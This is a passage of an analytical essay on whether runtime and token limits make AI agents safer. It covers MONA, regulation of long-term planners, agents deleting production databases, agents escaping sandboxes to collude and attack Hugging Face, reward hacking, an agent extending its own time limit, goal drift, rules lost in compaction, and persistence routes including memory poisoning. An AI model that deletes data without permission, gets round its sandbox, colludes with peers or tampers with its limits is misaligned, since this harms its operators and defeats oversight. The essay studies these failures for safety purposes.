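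Removing an incentive doesn't guarantee that the behavior disappears. An agent might find a longer hack by chance because its opening steps also earn immediate reward. A model may also have acquired goals from other parts of its training. The human writing it learned from is full of people pursuing long-term plans, and "get more users" may be a simpler goal to learn than "get more users before this session ends". The approval signal can also teach a model to look ahead. If reviewers reward new features that they expect to attract customers next year, a model could learn to predict next year's customers and choose its actions accordingly. The MONA experiments don't test these possibilities.

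Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because they thought the risks were still limited and monitoring would catch most reward hacking. The method also has the drawback that an agent trained this way would be unlikely to discover a strategy like the 37th move that the program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol, which experts took for a mistake until they saw how well it worked.

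### A proposal to ban capable long-term planners

Cohen, Kolt and colleagues raised the same concern about long horizons in a 2024 policy paper in *Science*, *Regulating advanced artificial agents*. They argued that long-term planning agents in general, whether or not developers train them by reinforcement learning, have an incentive to deceive people and escape human control. They also thought that tests of a sufficiently capable agent would probably not reveal this. According to a 2024 summary of the same title by CHAI, the Berkeley research center where Cohen was a fellow, testers can't easily find out whether an agent would evade human control without giving it a chance to do so.

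The article proposed that developers "should not be permitted to build sufficiently capable LTPAs" (long-term planning agents). It also proposed mandatory reporting and strict controls on the resources needed to build them.

This rule would apply to what developers build. A customer who runs a long-term planner for only 20 minutes at a time doesn't change what it plans for, so a runtime limit would presumably not exempt it. An agent trained on a short horizon might fall outside the rule, but a regulator would need to verify the horizon, and the experiments by Krueger and colleagues suggest that this would be hard. Even if a developer truthfully reported that every reward was confined to one episode, selection between episodes could have produced an agent that acts for the sake of later ones. MONA agents would be another difficult case, since they can follow long plans that their overseers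 approved one step at a time.

*Position* (2025), which builds on the *Science* proposal, argues that regulators should instead look at the sequences of actions an agent takes autonomously. These sequences are easier to observe than a planning horizon, and an operator can control them with a runtime limit and required approvals. But they measure how far an agent can go without human involvement, and two agents with the same permitted sequence could have very different aims.

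### Copies that share a policy

In reinforcement learning, a policy is the rule that determines what an agent does in each situation. Every session of the same model uses the same policy, because a reset doesn't undo the model's training.

Suppose a model has learned to check a project's notes folder when it starts work and write in it before it finishes. On Monday, one session leaves a half-finished plan there. On Tuesday, a new session with no memory of Monday's opens the folder, finds the plan and continues it. The two sessions never agreed on where to leave notes. They both use the folder because the model learned to do so in training.

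Training on separate sessions would reinforce looking for notes, because a useful note saves work in the session where the agent finds it. Writing a note takes effort now and helps only later, so rewards confined to one session should discourage it. But the effort may be tiny, and reviewers may reward well-documented work for ordinary reasons. If the developer also selects between versions by their performance over many sessions, the numbers in the two-episode example apply, and the version that both writes and looks for notes will tend to be selected.

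The habit of looking for notes and leaving new ones doesn't require a hidden goal, and in most projects it would be helpful. But it means an agent can continue a plan across sessions without remembering that it has one. If an operator empties the notes folder on Monday night, the plan is gone, but the agent will still look for notes on Tuesday and leave new ones for Wednesday's session.

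## How much harm fits inside a single session?

Deleting an agent's saved notes, or training it to ignore what happens next week, helps only against plans that last longer than one session. Of the two limits, only the runtime limit can prevent damage within a session, and incidents from 2025 and 2026 suggest that serious damage can take very little time.

### Deletions that took one command

In April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses, and the backups stored beside it. Founder Jer Crane wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the deletion took nine seconds and a single request to the hosting provider, Railway.

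The agent was assigned a routine task in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. According to an account on bubbles.town, it ran into a credential that didn't match and tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume. It searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. The token was meant for adding and removing web domains, but Railway also accepted it for deleting production storage and didn't ask for confirmation. Railway kept the backups on the same volume, so the deletion removed them too.

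The nine seconds probably cover only the deletion, because the agent had already spent time working on its task and searching for a token. A limit that ended the session during the search would have saved the database, but nobody could have known in advance where to set it.

The disruption lasted more than 30 hours, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds*. PocketOS eventually recovered the data with help from Railway's chief executive. The Verge cautioned that some details of the deletion come from the chatbot's own account, which may be unreliable.

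The investor Jason Lemkin had reported a similar deletion in July 2025. Replit's coding agent deleted his live database even though he had told it to change nothing without permission. It then told him, wrongly, that he couldn't restore the data.

Ash, one of the OpenClaw agents that Shapira and colleagues ran in February 2026, cut off its own access to email in a single operation, after an exchange that took several days. A researcher who wasn't Ash's owner sent it a fictional password, asked it to keep the password secret, and later asked it to delete the email. Ash had no tool for deleting a single email. Under further pressure, it proposed resetting the whole email account on its machine, which it called the "nuclear" option. The researcher approved this twice, and Ash ran the reset without reliably checking that the secret was gone.

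In a slower failure from the same study, an agent told to check its email and respond when appropriate kept replying to emails it had already answered. The researchers revised the instructions over several days and finally restricted the agent to unread messages.

| Incident | Time elapsed | Permissions held | Damage | Could people undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Nine seconds for the deletion | A token that could delete production storage | Live database and nearby backups, with over 30 hours of disruption | Yes, with the provider's help |
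| Replit, July 2025 | No reliable figure | Write access to the live database | Live database | Yes, by restoring an earlier version |
| Ash's email reset, February 2026 | One operation, after days of messages | Unrestricted command-line access and its own email account | The agent's access to its email | Probably, since the reset was local to its machine |
| Repeated email replies, February 2026 | Until people changed the instructions | Permission to send email | Duplicate replies | Not for emails already sent |

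In the three destructive cases, any practical runtime limit would have left the agent enough time to run the command that did the damage. Recovery depended on whether someone else still had a copy of what the agent had removed.

We can't tell from these cases how often such incidents happen. People tend to publicize the dramatic ones, and Shapira and colleagues deliberately tried to break their agents. They also ignored OpenClaw's security advice against giving untrusted people a direct channel to an agent.

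### Measuring tasks in human hours

Deleting a database is easy for an agent that holds the right token. Breaking into a company's network takes many steps that depend on one another, so a runtime limit could do more to prevent it. To choose that limit, an operator needs a rough idea of how hard a task the agent can finish.

The best-known measure is METR's time horizon, which Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model completes half the time. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays professionals to attempt most of them and averages their successful times. It then runs each agent six times on every task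 and fits a curve to the results. If *t* is the human time for a task and *h* is the 50% horizon, the curve has the form

*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*),

where *p* is the agent's chance of success and *β* sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. The 80% horizon is *h* × 4^(−1/*β*), so if *β* were 1 it would be a quarter of the 50% horizon. With the same *β*, the agent would still have a one-in-five chance at a task four times as long as its 50% horizon. An operator should therefore not treat the horizon as a ceiling.

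The curve also averages over very different tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Horizons have grown quickly. In March 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was around 50 minutes. By May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview's was at least 16 hours, although The Decoder notes that only five of METR's 228 tasks were that long, which makes estimates in this range unstable. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on November 20, adds longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week,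 and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The human times in the new suite are mostly estimates.

The trend is more reliable than any single figure. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the differences between the people METR timed could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. How METR scores cheating can matter even more. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) gives GPT-5.6 Sol a horizon of 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success.

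Equal multiples of human time also aren't equal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

Time horizons may be far shorter on messy real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Faisal reports the internal figures as about 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. In METR's update, models also did poorly at tasks that required judgment, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations the models designed good enough to use.

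Models do worse on messy work, but that is only partly reassuring about attacks. An agent trying to steal a password or run an exploit can usually see whether it succeeded, so those tasks are more like METR's original ones than like choosing a research direction. Sabotage that has to fool an experienced colleague for months is probably closer to messy work.

### Converting a horizon into a time limit

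METR says that a time horizon measures a task's difficulty, not how long the AI spends on it. A 16-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that an agent can run for 16 hours, or that a 15-hour limit would keep it below its full ability. On tasks they complete, agents are typically several times faster than people, partly because they take fewer actions and look up fewer things. METR doesn't publish exact times, because they vary with the company serving the model and with the harness.

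Suppose an agent works five times as fast as a person. A limit of *T* minutes then leaves room for tasks that take a person 5 × *T* minutes:

| Runtime limit | Human length of the longest task that fits |
|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 20 minutes | 1 hour and 40 minutes |
| 1 hour | 5 hours |
| 8 hours | 40 hours, or about a work week |

Whether an agent succeeds at a task that fits in the session depends on its horizon. An eight-hour limit barely restricts a single attempt by a model with a 30-minute horizon, because the model will usually fail at long tasks anyway. The same limit could stop a model with a horizon of a work week from finishing a long task.

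The factor of five is only an illustration, and an operator would have to measure the real factor for each agent. That factor can rise without any visible change in the product if the provider starts serving the same model faster. A token limit avoids this problem, but it too allows more work if a new model needs fewer tokens for the same task.

METR's times also come from people who are new to a project. Someone who already knows the system would usually finish sooner, so a task that METR counts as two hours may take an experienced employee much less time.

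### What a larger token budget adds to a cyberattack

UK AISI has directly measured how a token limit changes what agents can do in simulated cyberattacks. One of its test suites consists of narrow tasks, such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a single program. *More compute, more capability* reports that on these tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task lengthens the best models' 80% time horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours.

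The budget rose twentyfold and the horizon sevenfold. If the two are related by a power law, its exponent is log 7 / log 20, or about 0.65. Halving the budget would then shorten the horizon by a little over a third, and cutting the horizon to a tenth would require a budget about 35 times smaller. A token limit therefore has to be very low to make a large difference, and a limit that low would also rule out legitimate tasks of the same length as the harmful ones.

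Even a low limit may still allow hard attacks. The test suite in UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* included six tasks estimated to take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at all six, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens on each. GPT-5.5 succeeded on every attempt at five of them under the same limit, and at the sixth after UK AISI removed the limit.

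Longer attacks provide better evidence that a limit can help. UK AISI's "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step corporate network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. With budgets of up to 100 million, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview also completed "Cooling Tower", another simulated attack, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10 attempts. More recently, The Decoder reported that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 complete nearly all of "The Last Ones".

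A strict limit of 10 million tokens would therefore have prevented every full completion of "The Last Ones" that UK AISI recorded in the earlier tests. It wouldn't necessarily have prevented harm, because an attacker may only want something obtained at an intermediate step, such as a set of stolen passwords.

An agent's success rate grows roughly with the logarithm of its token budget. In an earlier analysis, AISI found that each doubling of the tokens per attempt added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Reducing a limit from 100 million tokens to 50 million would then lower the success rate only as much as reducing it from 2 million to 1 million. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, which covers seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, reports the same pattern on two simulated networks, with no leveling off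 in performance.

Extra tokens may not always keep improving performance. MIRI, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, found in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* that performance leveled off past a certain number of tokens in every release period it examined. UK AISI also saw every model's performance level off on a set of healthcare questions. It thinks extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, such as by testing an exploit. If so, a token limit restricts cyberattacks more than tasks with little feedback.

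The simulations leave out some obstacles that real attackers face. The agent starts with access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to obtain. AISI also notes that the networks have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts. Defenders could slow an agent down or force it to start again, and the same limit would then stop more attacks.

UK AISI says small budgets are a problem for testing because they hide what a model can do. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) compares testing a model on a small budget to assessing a human expert under severe time pressure. But an operator who enforces the same budget in real use has a reason to look at the low-budget score, because the agent will work under that limit. The score stops being relevant if a later session can continue from where the last one stopped.

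The success rate for a single session also becomes misleading if the agent gets many attempts. If each session has an independent chance *p* of completing an attack, the chance that at least one of *n* sessions succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At GPT-5.5's rate of 3 in 10, four sessions would have a 76% chance of at least one success. If a much stricter limit reduced the rate to 1 in 100, a hundred sessions would still have a 63% chance. Real attempts aren't fully independent, because a model may fail at the same obstacle every time, but the risk from repeated attempts is another reason to limit how often sessions start.

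### 72,000 actions in an hour

An agent that takes one action every 5 seconds takes 240 actions in 20 minutes and 720 in an hour. If an operator runs 100 such sessions in parallel, the agents take 72,000 actions in an hour. A person who spent 10 seconds checking each action would need 200 hours, or five weeks of full-time work, to review them all.

If the operator shortens each of the 100 sessions to 20 minutes, the agents still take 24,000 actions in total. To reduce that total to 720, the number one agent takes in an hour, the operator would have to stop each session after 36 seconds.

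Parallel sessions help with some harmful tasks much more than others. Searching a thousand code repositories for passwords is easy to divide among sessions, so limiting each session barely slows the search. METR similarly counts a thousand separate one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. An intrusion in which each discovery determines the next step is harder to divide. A hundred agents with 20 minutes each have about as much total time as one agent with 33 hours, but they may not get as far unless they can pass on what they learn.

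### Harms that need time and harms that need one action

Some harms grow with the time an agent spends causing them. If an agent mistakenly rents a machine for $30 an hour, a 20-minute session limit keeps the cost to $10, provided the limit also shuts down the machine. An agent that sends a duplicate email every 5 seconds can send 240 in 20 minutes, and a 10-minute limit would halve that number.

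The amount of data an agent can copy also grows with time, but the damage may not grow with the volume. At 10 megabytes per second, an agent could copy 12 gigabytes in 20 minutes. A list of 100,000 customers, at 200 bytes each, is only 20 megabytes, which the agent could copy in 2 seconds. An access key would fit in one short message. A runtime limit can therefore stop an agent from stealing all of a large video archive while doing almost nothing to protect the company's passwords.

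Other harms need only one action once the agent has the necessary access. A session limit prevents the whole loss if the session ends before the agent can take that action, and none of it otherwise. In a long intrusion, reaching that point may take many hours, so a limit can work. In the PocketOS case, the agent needed only to find a token in a file, so a limit would have been less likely to help.

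| Harm | What determines its size | What a runtime limit bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on computing | Price per hour, running time and number of machines | The total, if the limit also stops the machines |
| Copying data | Connection speed, and how valuable the data is | The volume, but not the value of a small file |
| An intrusion with many steps | How far the agent gets | The chance of finishing, if no later session continues the attack |
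| Deletion | What the credentials can reach and whether a separate copy exists | Very little once the agent has access |
| Payment | The largest payment the account allows | The number of payments, but not the size of the first |
| Publication | How sensitive the material is and how many people copy it | Very little once the agent can post |

The damage from a single action can continue long after the agent stops. The disruption at PocketOS lasted at least 12,000 times as long as the deletion. A published secret can keep spreading even if the company removes the post within a minute, because other people may still have copies.

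The same kind of harm may or may not fit inside a single session, depending on what the agent has permission to do. An agent that can transfer $50,000 at once can lose all of it in its first 5 seconds. With a $500 cap on each transfer, like the one in Brooker's refund policy, and one transfer every 5 seconds, the same loss takes more than 8 minutes, so a 4-minute limit would prevent about half of it. Deletion is harder to split into small steps because a storage provider often treats an entire database as a single object that one command can remove.

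## Do agents misbehave more the longer they run?

An agent can do more damage in an hour than in ten minutes even if its behavior never changes. Runtime limits would be more valuable if agents also became more likely to start misbehaving as a session went on. This likelihood, called the hazard rate, is the chance per unit of running time that an agent starts to misbehave if it hasn't already. Many short sessions are safer than one long session with the same total running time if the hazard rate rises during a session, but may be no safer otherwise.

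### OpenAI's finding on reasoning effort

The most direct evidence comes from a July 2026 test in which OpenAI ran its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks. In each task, an agent has to exploit a particular weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but many found an unsanctioned message board, and some went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

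In its August 2026 technical report, OpenAI found that the longer a model was allowed to work, the more likely it was to probe its sandbox and eventually join the message board. The company had given agents a range of reasoning budgets, which limit how much text a model can produce while thinking. Some budgets were far larger than those in its products because OpenAI wanted to measure the models' maximum ability.

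This is a good reason to limit a single session, but it doesn't show that the hazard rate rises. OpenAI's chart compares the share of agents that took part at each level of reasoning effort, and that share would grow with session length even if the hazard rate stayed constant. At 1% per hour, for example, about 1% of agents would have misbehaved after one hour and almost 10% after ten.

Task difficulty complicates the finding further. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model, yet 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among them. An unsolved task was therefore almost 50 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved.

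Many of the unsolved tasks may be impossible. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), ExploitGym's creators estimate that about 30–40% of the programs can't be exploited through the intended weakness. That is more than 22%, presumably because models sometimes find the right answer another way.

### One long session or a hundred short ones

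Suppose an agent has 100 hours of work to do, and the operator can run it as one session or as a hundred one-hour sessions. The chance that the agent misbehaves in a session is 1 − e^(−*H*), where *H* is the cumulative hazard, or the hazard rate added up over the session. When *H* is small, this chance is almost equal to *H*.

With a constant hazard rate of 0.0001 per hour, *H* for the long session is 100 × 0.0001 = 0.01, or a risk of about 1%. Each short session has an *H* of 0.0001, so a hundred of them also total 0.01, and splitting the work does not change the total risk.

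Now suppose the hazard rate rises, so that *H* after *t* hours is (*t*/1000)². The long session again has an *H* of 0.01, but a one-hour session has an *H* of one in a million, so the hundred short sessions together carry a risk of about 0.01%. Splitting the work cuts the risk by a factor of about 100 because no session reaches the later hours, when the rate is highest.

The rate could also fall over time. An agent might make its worst mistakes early, before it has learned which database is live and which is a test copy. If *H* is 0.001 × √*t*, the long session still carries a 1% risk, but the short sessions together carry almost 10%, because each one starts with the most dangerous period.

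| Hazard rate over time | Cumulative hazard after *t* hours | Risk in one 100-hour session | Total risk in a hundred 1-hour sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.0001 × *t* | About 1% | About 1% |
| Rising | (*t*/1000)² | About 1% | About 0.01% |
| Falling | 0.001 × √*t* | About 1% | Almost 10% |

Even when the hazard rate rises during a run, splitting the run into sessions helps only if the reset removes the cause of the rise. If the cause survives in saved notes, each session starts at the hazard rate where the last one stopped, and the total risk is 1% again. If half of the cumulative hazard came from the context and half from saved notes, splitting would lower the risk to about 0.5%, and even shorter sessions would hardly lower it further.

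Other measures can lower the hazard rate without changing the session length. In an evaluation after the incident, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's harness and standing instructions. That reduction is as large as the one from splitting the session in the example with a rising hazard rate.

### Time or frustration?

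Agents with solvable tasks usually finish and stop, while agents with impossible tasks may continue until their budget runs out. The longest sessions will therefore tend to be those where the agent is stuck, which can make the risk of misbehavior at any given moment appear to rise with runtime when it doesn't.

In a hypothetical group of 100 agents, 78 have solvable tasks, finish after an hour, and have a hazard rate of 0.1% per hour. The other 22 are stuck on impossible tasks and have a rate of 5% per hour for as long as they run. The average rate is about 1.2% in the first hour and 5% after that, because only the stuck agents are still running. No agent has become more dangerous, and restarting the stuck ones every hour with the same tasks wouldn't lower their rate.

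Two cases from OpenAI's training runs suggest that being stuck strongly affects whether an agent misbehaves. In May, an agent had a spreadsheet task that depended on files in Google Drive, but it had no internet access. After reasoning for a long time, it tried to break into a software package server, one of the few tools it could reach. Another agent had to publish a post showing a specific update time on a site that had no way to set it. The agent searched its environment, discovered that its browser had full control over the machine, and used this to change the time. It received a positive reward for doing so.

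*Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) makes a similar argument in general terms. It focuses on pressure that comes from the task itself rather than from threatening prompts, and proposes that this pressure leads agents to put finishing the task ahead of following safety rules.

Running time still matters, because an agent needs time to find out that it is stuck. The agent that started the main message board discovered that it could write to a shared server, and about seven hours later it concluded that its task was impossible and asked others for help. A one-hour limit might have ended its session before then. But if it had saved a note that the task was impossible, the next session could have started looking for a way around it immediately.

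Longer sessions also gave agents more time to come across messages from other agents. METR found that agents that discovered the board during the attack on Hugging Face joined in very quickly, so they didn't need to run for many hours first. One agent recognized that the attack was outside its intended scope but reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

Being stuck therefore looks like a more important cause than running time in this incident, although OpenAI's data can't fully separate the two. A better test would give some agents the same impossible task with different budgets, and others a long series of solvable tasks. If the second group rarely misbehaved even after days of work, running time alone would be an unlikely cause.

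### Goal drift

A long session could also make an agent lose track of its task. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied goal drift, the tendency to move away from an assigned goal over time. They put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund with a goal such as minimizing the carbon emissions of the companies it owned. News articles and emails then pushed the agent toward a conflicting goal, such as profit.

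The main drift score measures how much this pressure reduces the share of its budget that an agent invests in line with its goal. If the share falls from 80% to 60%, the score is 0.2. When the instructions simply told agents to maximize profit, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. More forceful instructions reduced drift significantly in every case.

In a harder version, the agent had to pursue the opposite goal as a temporary step, for up to 64 rounds, before returning to its real goal. Agents drifted more the longer this step lasted, but the models differed greatly. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 rounds, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted only minimally after 64 rounds and more than 90,000 tokens. Agents were more likely to fail by keeping investments they should have sold than by buying the wrong ones.

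To test whether length itself caused the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary phase with a message of the same length that repeated a single token. Drift was much lower in almost every case. When they instead filled the phase with examples of the agent giving nonsensical replies, drift increased with the number of examples. This suggests that agents copy their earlier behavior, although most of the correlations weren't statistically significant. If they do, a long record of good behavior could even reduce drift.

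Newer models are much more resistant to drift. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the pressure test ten times on each of several models from 2025. Over 30 rounds, all of them showed practically no drift, unlike the older GPT-4o mini.

But many of the same models drifted when they took over from GPT-4o mini after it had already strayed from the assigned goal. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal. An agent's own history can have a similar effect. When the researchers rewrote a model's instructions to make low emissions the goal after 15 rounds of pursuing profit, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch. A reset would clear this history, but a new session that reads the previous session's log could continue the drift.

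Simulated funds are quite different from most real work. In coding, *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) reports that agents tended to violate their instructions more over time, particularly when comments in the code pressured them to. The three models tested readily abandoned instructions that conflicted with security or privacy, but resisted pressure to abandon those values. An attacker who can edit the code might exploit this by inventing a security concern. The study did only limited work on what caused the increase, so it doesn't show whether running time was responsible.

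### Rules lost in a summary

An agent can also lose its original rules in a long session when the harness replaces older messages with a summary, a process called compaction. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) studies this with recent models on long tasks. In one benchmark, agents had to recreate a program from scratch under three rules against cheating: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and don't build on or wrap the original.

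On average, about one of the three rules was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. In records of real coding sessions, summaries dropped instructions about how to work, and about what not to do, roughly six times as often as they dropped descriptions of what to build.

The agents could usually recover their progress by rereading their files, but the rules existed only in the conversation. For the two models with the largest context windows that compacted often enough to compare, earlier compaction made no measurable difference to task scores. A developer who looked only at the scores could miss that the agent had lost the rules.

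*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) measured how agents behave after losing a rule. In one scenario, the rule forbids sending email outside the company. After the agent has worked for a while, the harness compacts the conversation, and then someone asks the agent to email a contract to an outside lawyer. Across seven models and nine such rules, agents never broke a rule while it was in full view, but they broke rules 30% of the time after a single compaction.

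Agents never broke the rule when it was still in the summary, but they broke it 38% of the time when it was missing. Both figures include runs in which an attacker tried to get the rule removed. In a separate test, one model never broke the rule in a long conversation that the harness hadn't compacted, which suggests that length alone wasn't the cause. Violations increased by 50 percentage points for company-specific rules, but by only 6 points for rules against actions that models often refuse anyway.

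Chen's main tests used deliberately short summaries, so the 30% figure may be too high for many real systems. The violation rate was 28% when summaries were limited to 15 words and 7% when the limit was 300. But similar failures can happen in ordinary use. In an example from *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), a user asks an agent to suggest emails to delete, but not to act until told to. After compaction, the user asks it to continue, and it deletes ten emails without approval.

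Compaction raises the hazard in jumps rather than gradually. An operator could avoid the first jump by ending the session before the context fills up and giving the original instructions to a new one. A less disruptive solution is to keep the session running and make sure the rule is still in the context after compaction. In Chen's tests, violations didn't increase when the rule was in the system message, the standing instructions that many harnesses don't compact. Reinserting the rule after every compaction took only about 47 tokens and also brought violations back to zero in the main tests, though Chen reports that simple versions of this method can still fail.

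### How long agents run in practice

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows that most people's use of its coding agent, Claude Code, was far from these extremes in early 2026. Anthropic measured turns, which last from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then declined somewhat.

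A one-hour limit on each turn would therefore have affected fewer than one turn in a thousand. But many agents in OpenAI's ExploitGym tests ran for several days, so those tests may be weak evidence about agents whose users check on them every few minutes.

However, a session can contain many turns, and drift and compaction depend on what has accumulated over the whole session. A user who returns every minute can still be working with an agent that lost its instructions hours ago when the session was summarized, though frequent turns give the user more chances to notice. In Anthropic's data, experienced users let the agent work without approving each action in over 40% of sessions, compared with roughly 20% for new users, but they also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%.

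The long turns grew steadily longer, without jumps when new models came out. Anthropic suggests that users were learning to trust the agent and giving it more ambitious work. These figures cover only interactive sessions, so they leave out agents that run on a schedule, and they predate models that can finish work that would take a person a week.

### When the agent knows its time is running out

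In 2024, an automated research system called the AI Scientist edited code to extend the time limit on its experiments. Later tests have found more capable models tampering with graders, logs and other parts of their environment when they couldn't easily complete a task as intended. OpenAI says that all current frontier language models show some form of reward hacking. Operators should therefore assume that an agent may try to get around a time limit it can edit.

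A time limit may affect an agent's behavior if the agent knows about it, even if the agent can't change it. With five minutes left, an agent might skip a backup or a test that it would have run with an hour left, or take a risky shortcut because the proper method would take too long. The OpenAI incident provides little evidence about this kind of haste. METR didn't look closely at how agents cheated when their budgets were about to run out, and many of the most important agents stopped suddenly, apparently for some reason other than their budgets.

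There is better evidence that agents near the end of their budget have less to lose. Agents on the message board wanted to try experiments that could ruin the run of the agent carrying them out. Often, a coordinating agent assigned another to recruit agents with little budget left. An agent gives up a lot by breaking its own run if it still has a 50% chance of completing its task, but almost nothing if that chance has fallen to 1%.

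Remaining time wasn't the only factor. One agent agreed to an experiment despite having a very large budget left, because it thought its chances were already ruined. Another was close to finishing and had set up a script to send the others information about the scoring system. It deleted the script because it thought there was more than a 10% chance of spoiling its own result. Both agents based their decisions on what they thought they could still achieve. An impossible task reduces that, as does a deadline for an agent in the middle of a task.

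Splitting work into shorter sessions also creates more deadlines. In the example with a rising hazard, suppose every ending adds a risk of 0.01% because the agent rushes or has less to lose. One 100-hour session and a hundred one-hour sessions then carry the same total risk, 1.01%, but almost all of it comes from the long running time in the first case and from the endings in the second. Ten sessions of ten hours each carry a total risk of only about 0.2%.

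The numbers are invented, but they show that the shortest session isn't necessarily the safest. An operator could reduce the risk at each ending by stopping the agent between tasks. Hiding the deadline might also prevent haste, but the agent would then have no chance to leave its work in a safe state before the session ends.

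## Where can information survive when the model forgets?

Saved notes are only one way for a problem to pass from one session to the next. Information passes between sessions when something writes it, it lasts until the later session starts, and that session reads it. Preventing any one of these steps stops the transfer. For example, if an agent might leave a misleading note in a project folder on Monday, the operator could make the folder read-only beforehand, empty it on Monday night, or start Tuesday's session without access to it.

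Here, reading a file includes the harness running it, even if the model never sees the contents. For example, if an agent changes a startup script on Monday and the harness runs it on Tuesday, the change affects Tuesday's session.

Suppose an agent writes harmful information to a particular place with probability *w*. If it does, the information lasts with probability *s*, and if it lasts, a later session reads it and acts on it with probability *r*. The chance that all three happen is *w* × *s* × *r*, so halving any one of them halves that chance. But most agents can write to several such places. If nine independent routes each had a 5% chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be 37%.

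| Place | What can write to it | How long it lasts | What reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored memory | The agent, or the harness when it summarizes a session | Until somebody deletes the entry and any copies | Later sessions on related tasks |
| Project files and code repositories | Any session that can edit or commit files | As long as the project, often including old versions | Later sessions, and software that runs at startup |
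| Caches and shared services | Any session that uploads or requests something | Until the entry expires or somebody clears it | Other sessions that use the service |
| Public web pages | Any session or outsider that can post | Until the site removes the page, though copies may remain | Any session that can browse |
| Credentials and accounts | A session that creates a key or changes a permission | Until somebody revokes it | Anyone who uses the account or key |
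| Scheduled jobs and running processes | A session that can start them | Until they finish or somebody stops them | The session that the job wakes |
| Other agents' contexts | A session that can send messages | Until the receiving session ends | The agent that received the message |
| People | A session whose output somebody reads | As long as the person remembers or keeps it | Any session that the person later instructs |
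| Model weights | Sessions whose records the developer uses for training | As long as the model is in use | Every session of that model |

In *Reachability, Not Observation* (2026), a commercial coding agent listed every tool that its harness offered in one session and classified the tools by their effects. Of the 143 tools, 66 could leave something that survived a complete reset, by changing a repository or an outside service, publishing, sending a message, scheduling a future session or starting another agent. Removing the tools classified as reaching the network closed none of these routes, because other tools provided them.

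The numbers are rough because the agent based its classification on the tools' descriptions. Actually disconnecting the machine would presumably stop some of the messages and posts. Blocking tools by name did not rule out five of the ten kinds of effect, including changes to the repository, because the agent could get the same result from its command line.

### Memory poisoning from 2024 to 2026

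Stored memory is the best-studied place for information to survive because outsiders can exploit it. In an attack called memory poisoning, they plant text there to mislead the agent in later sessions.

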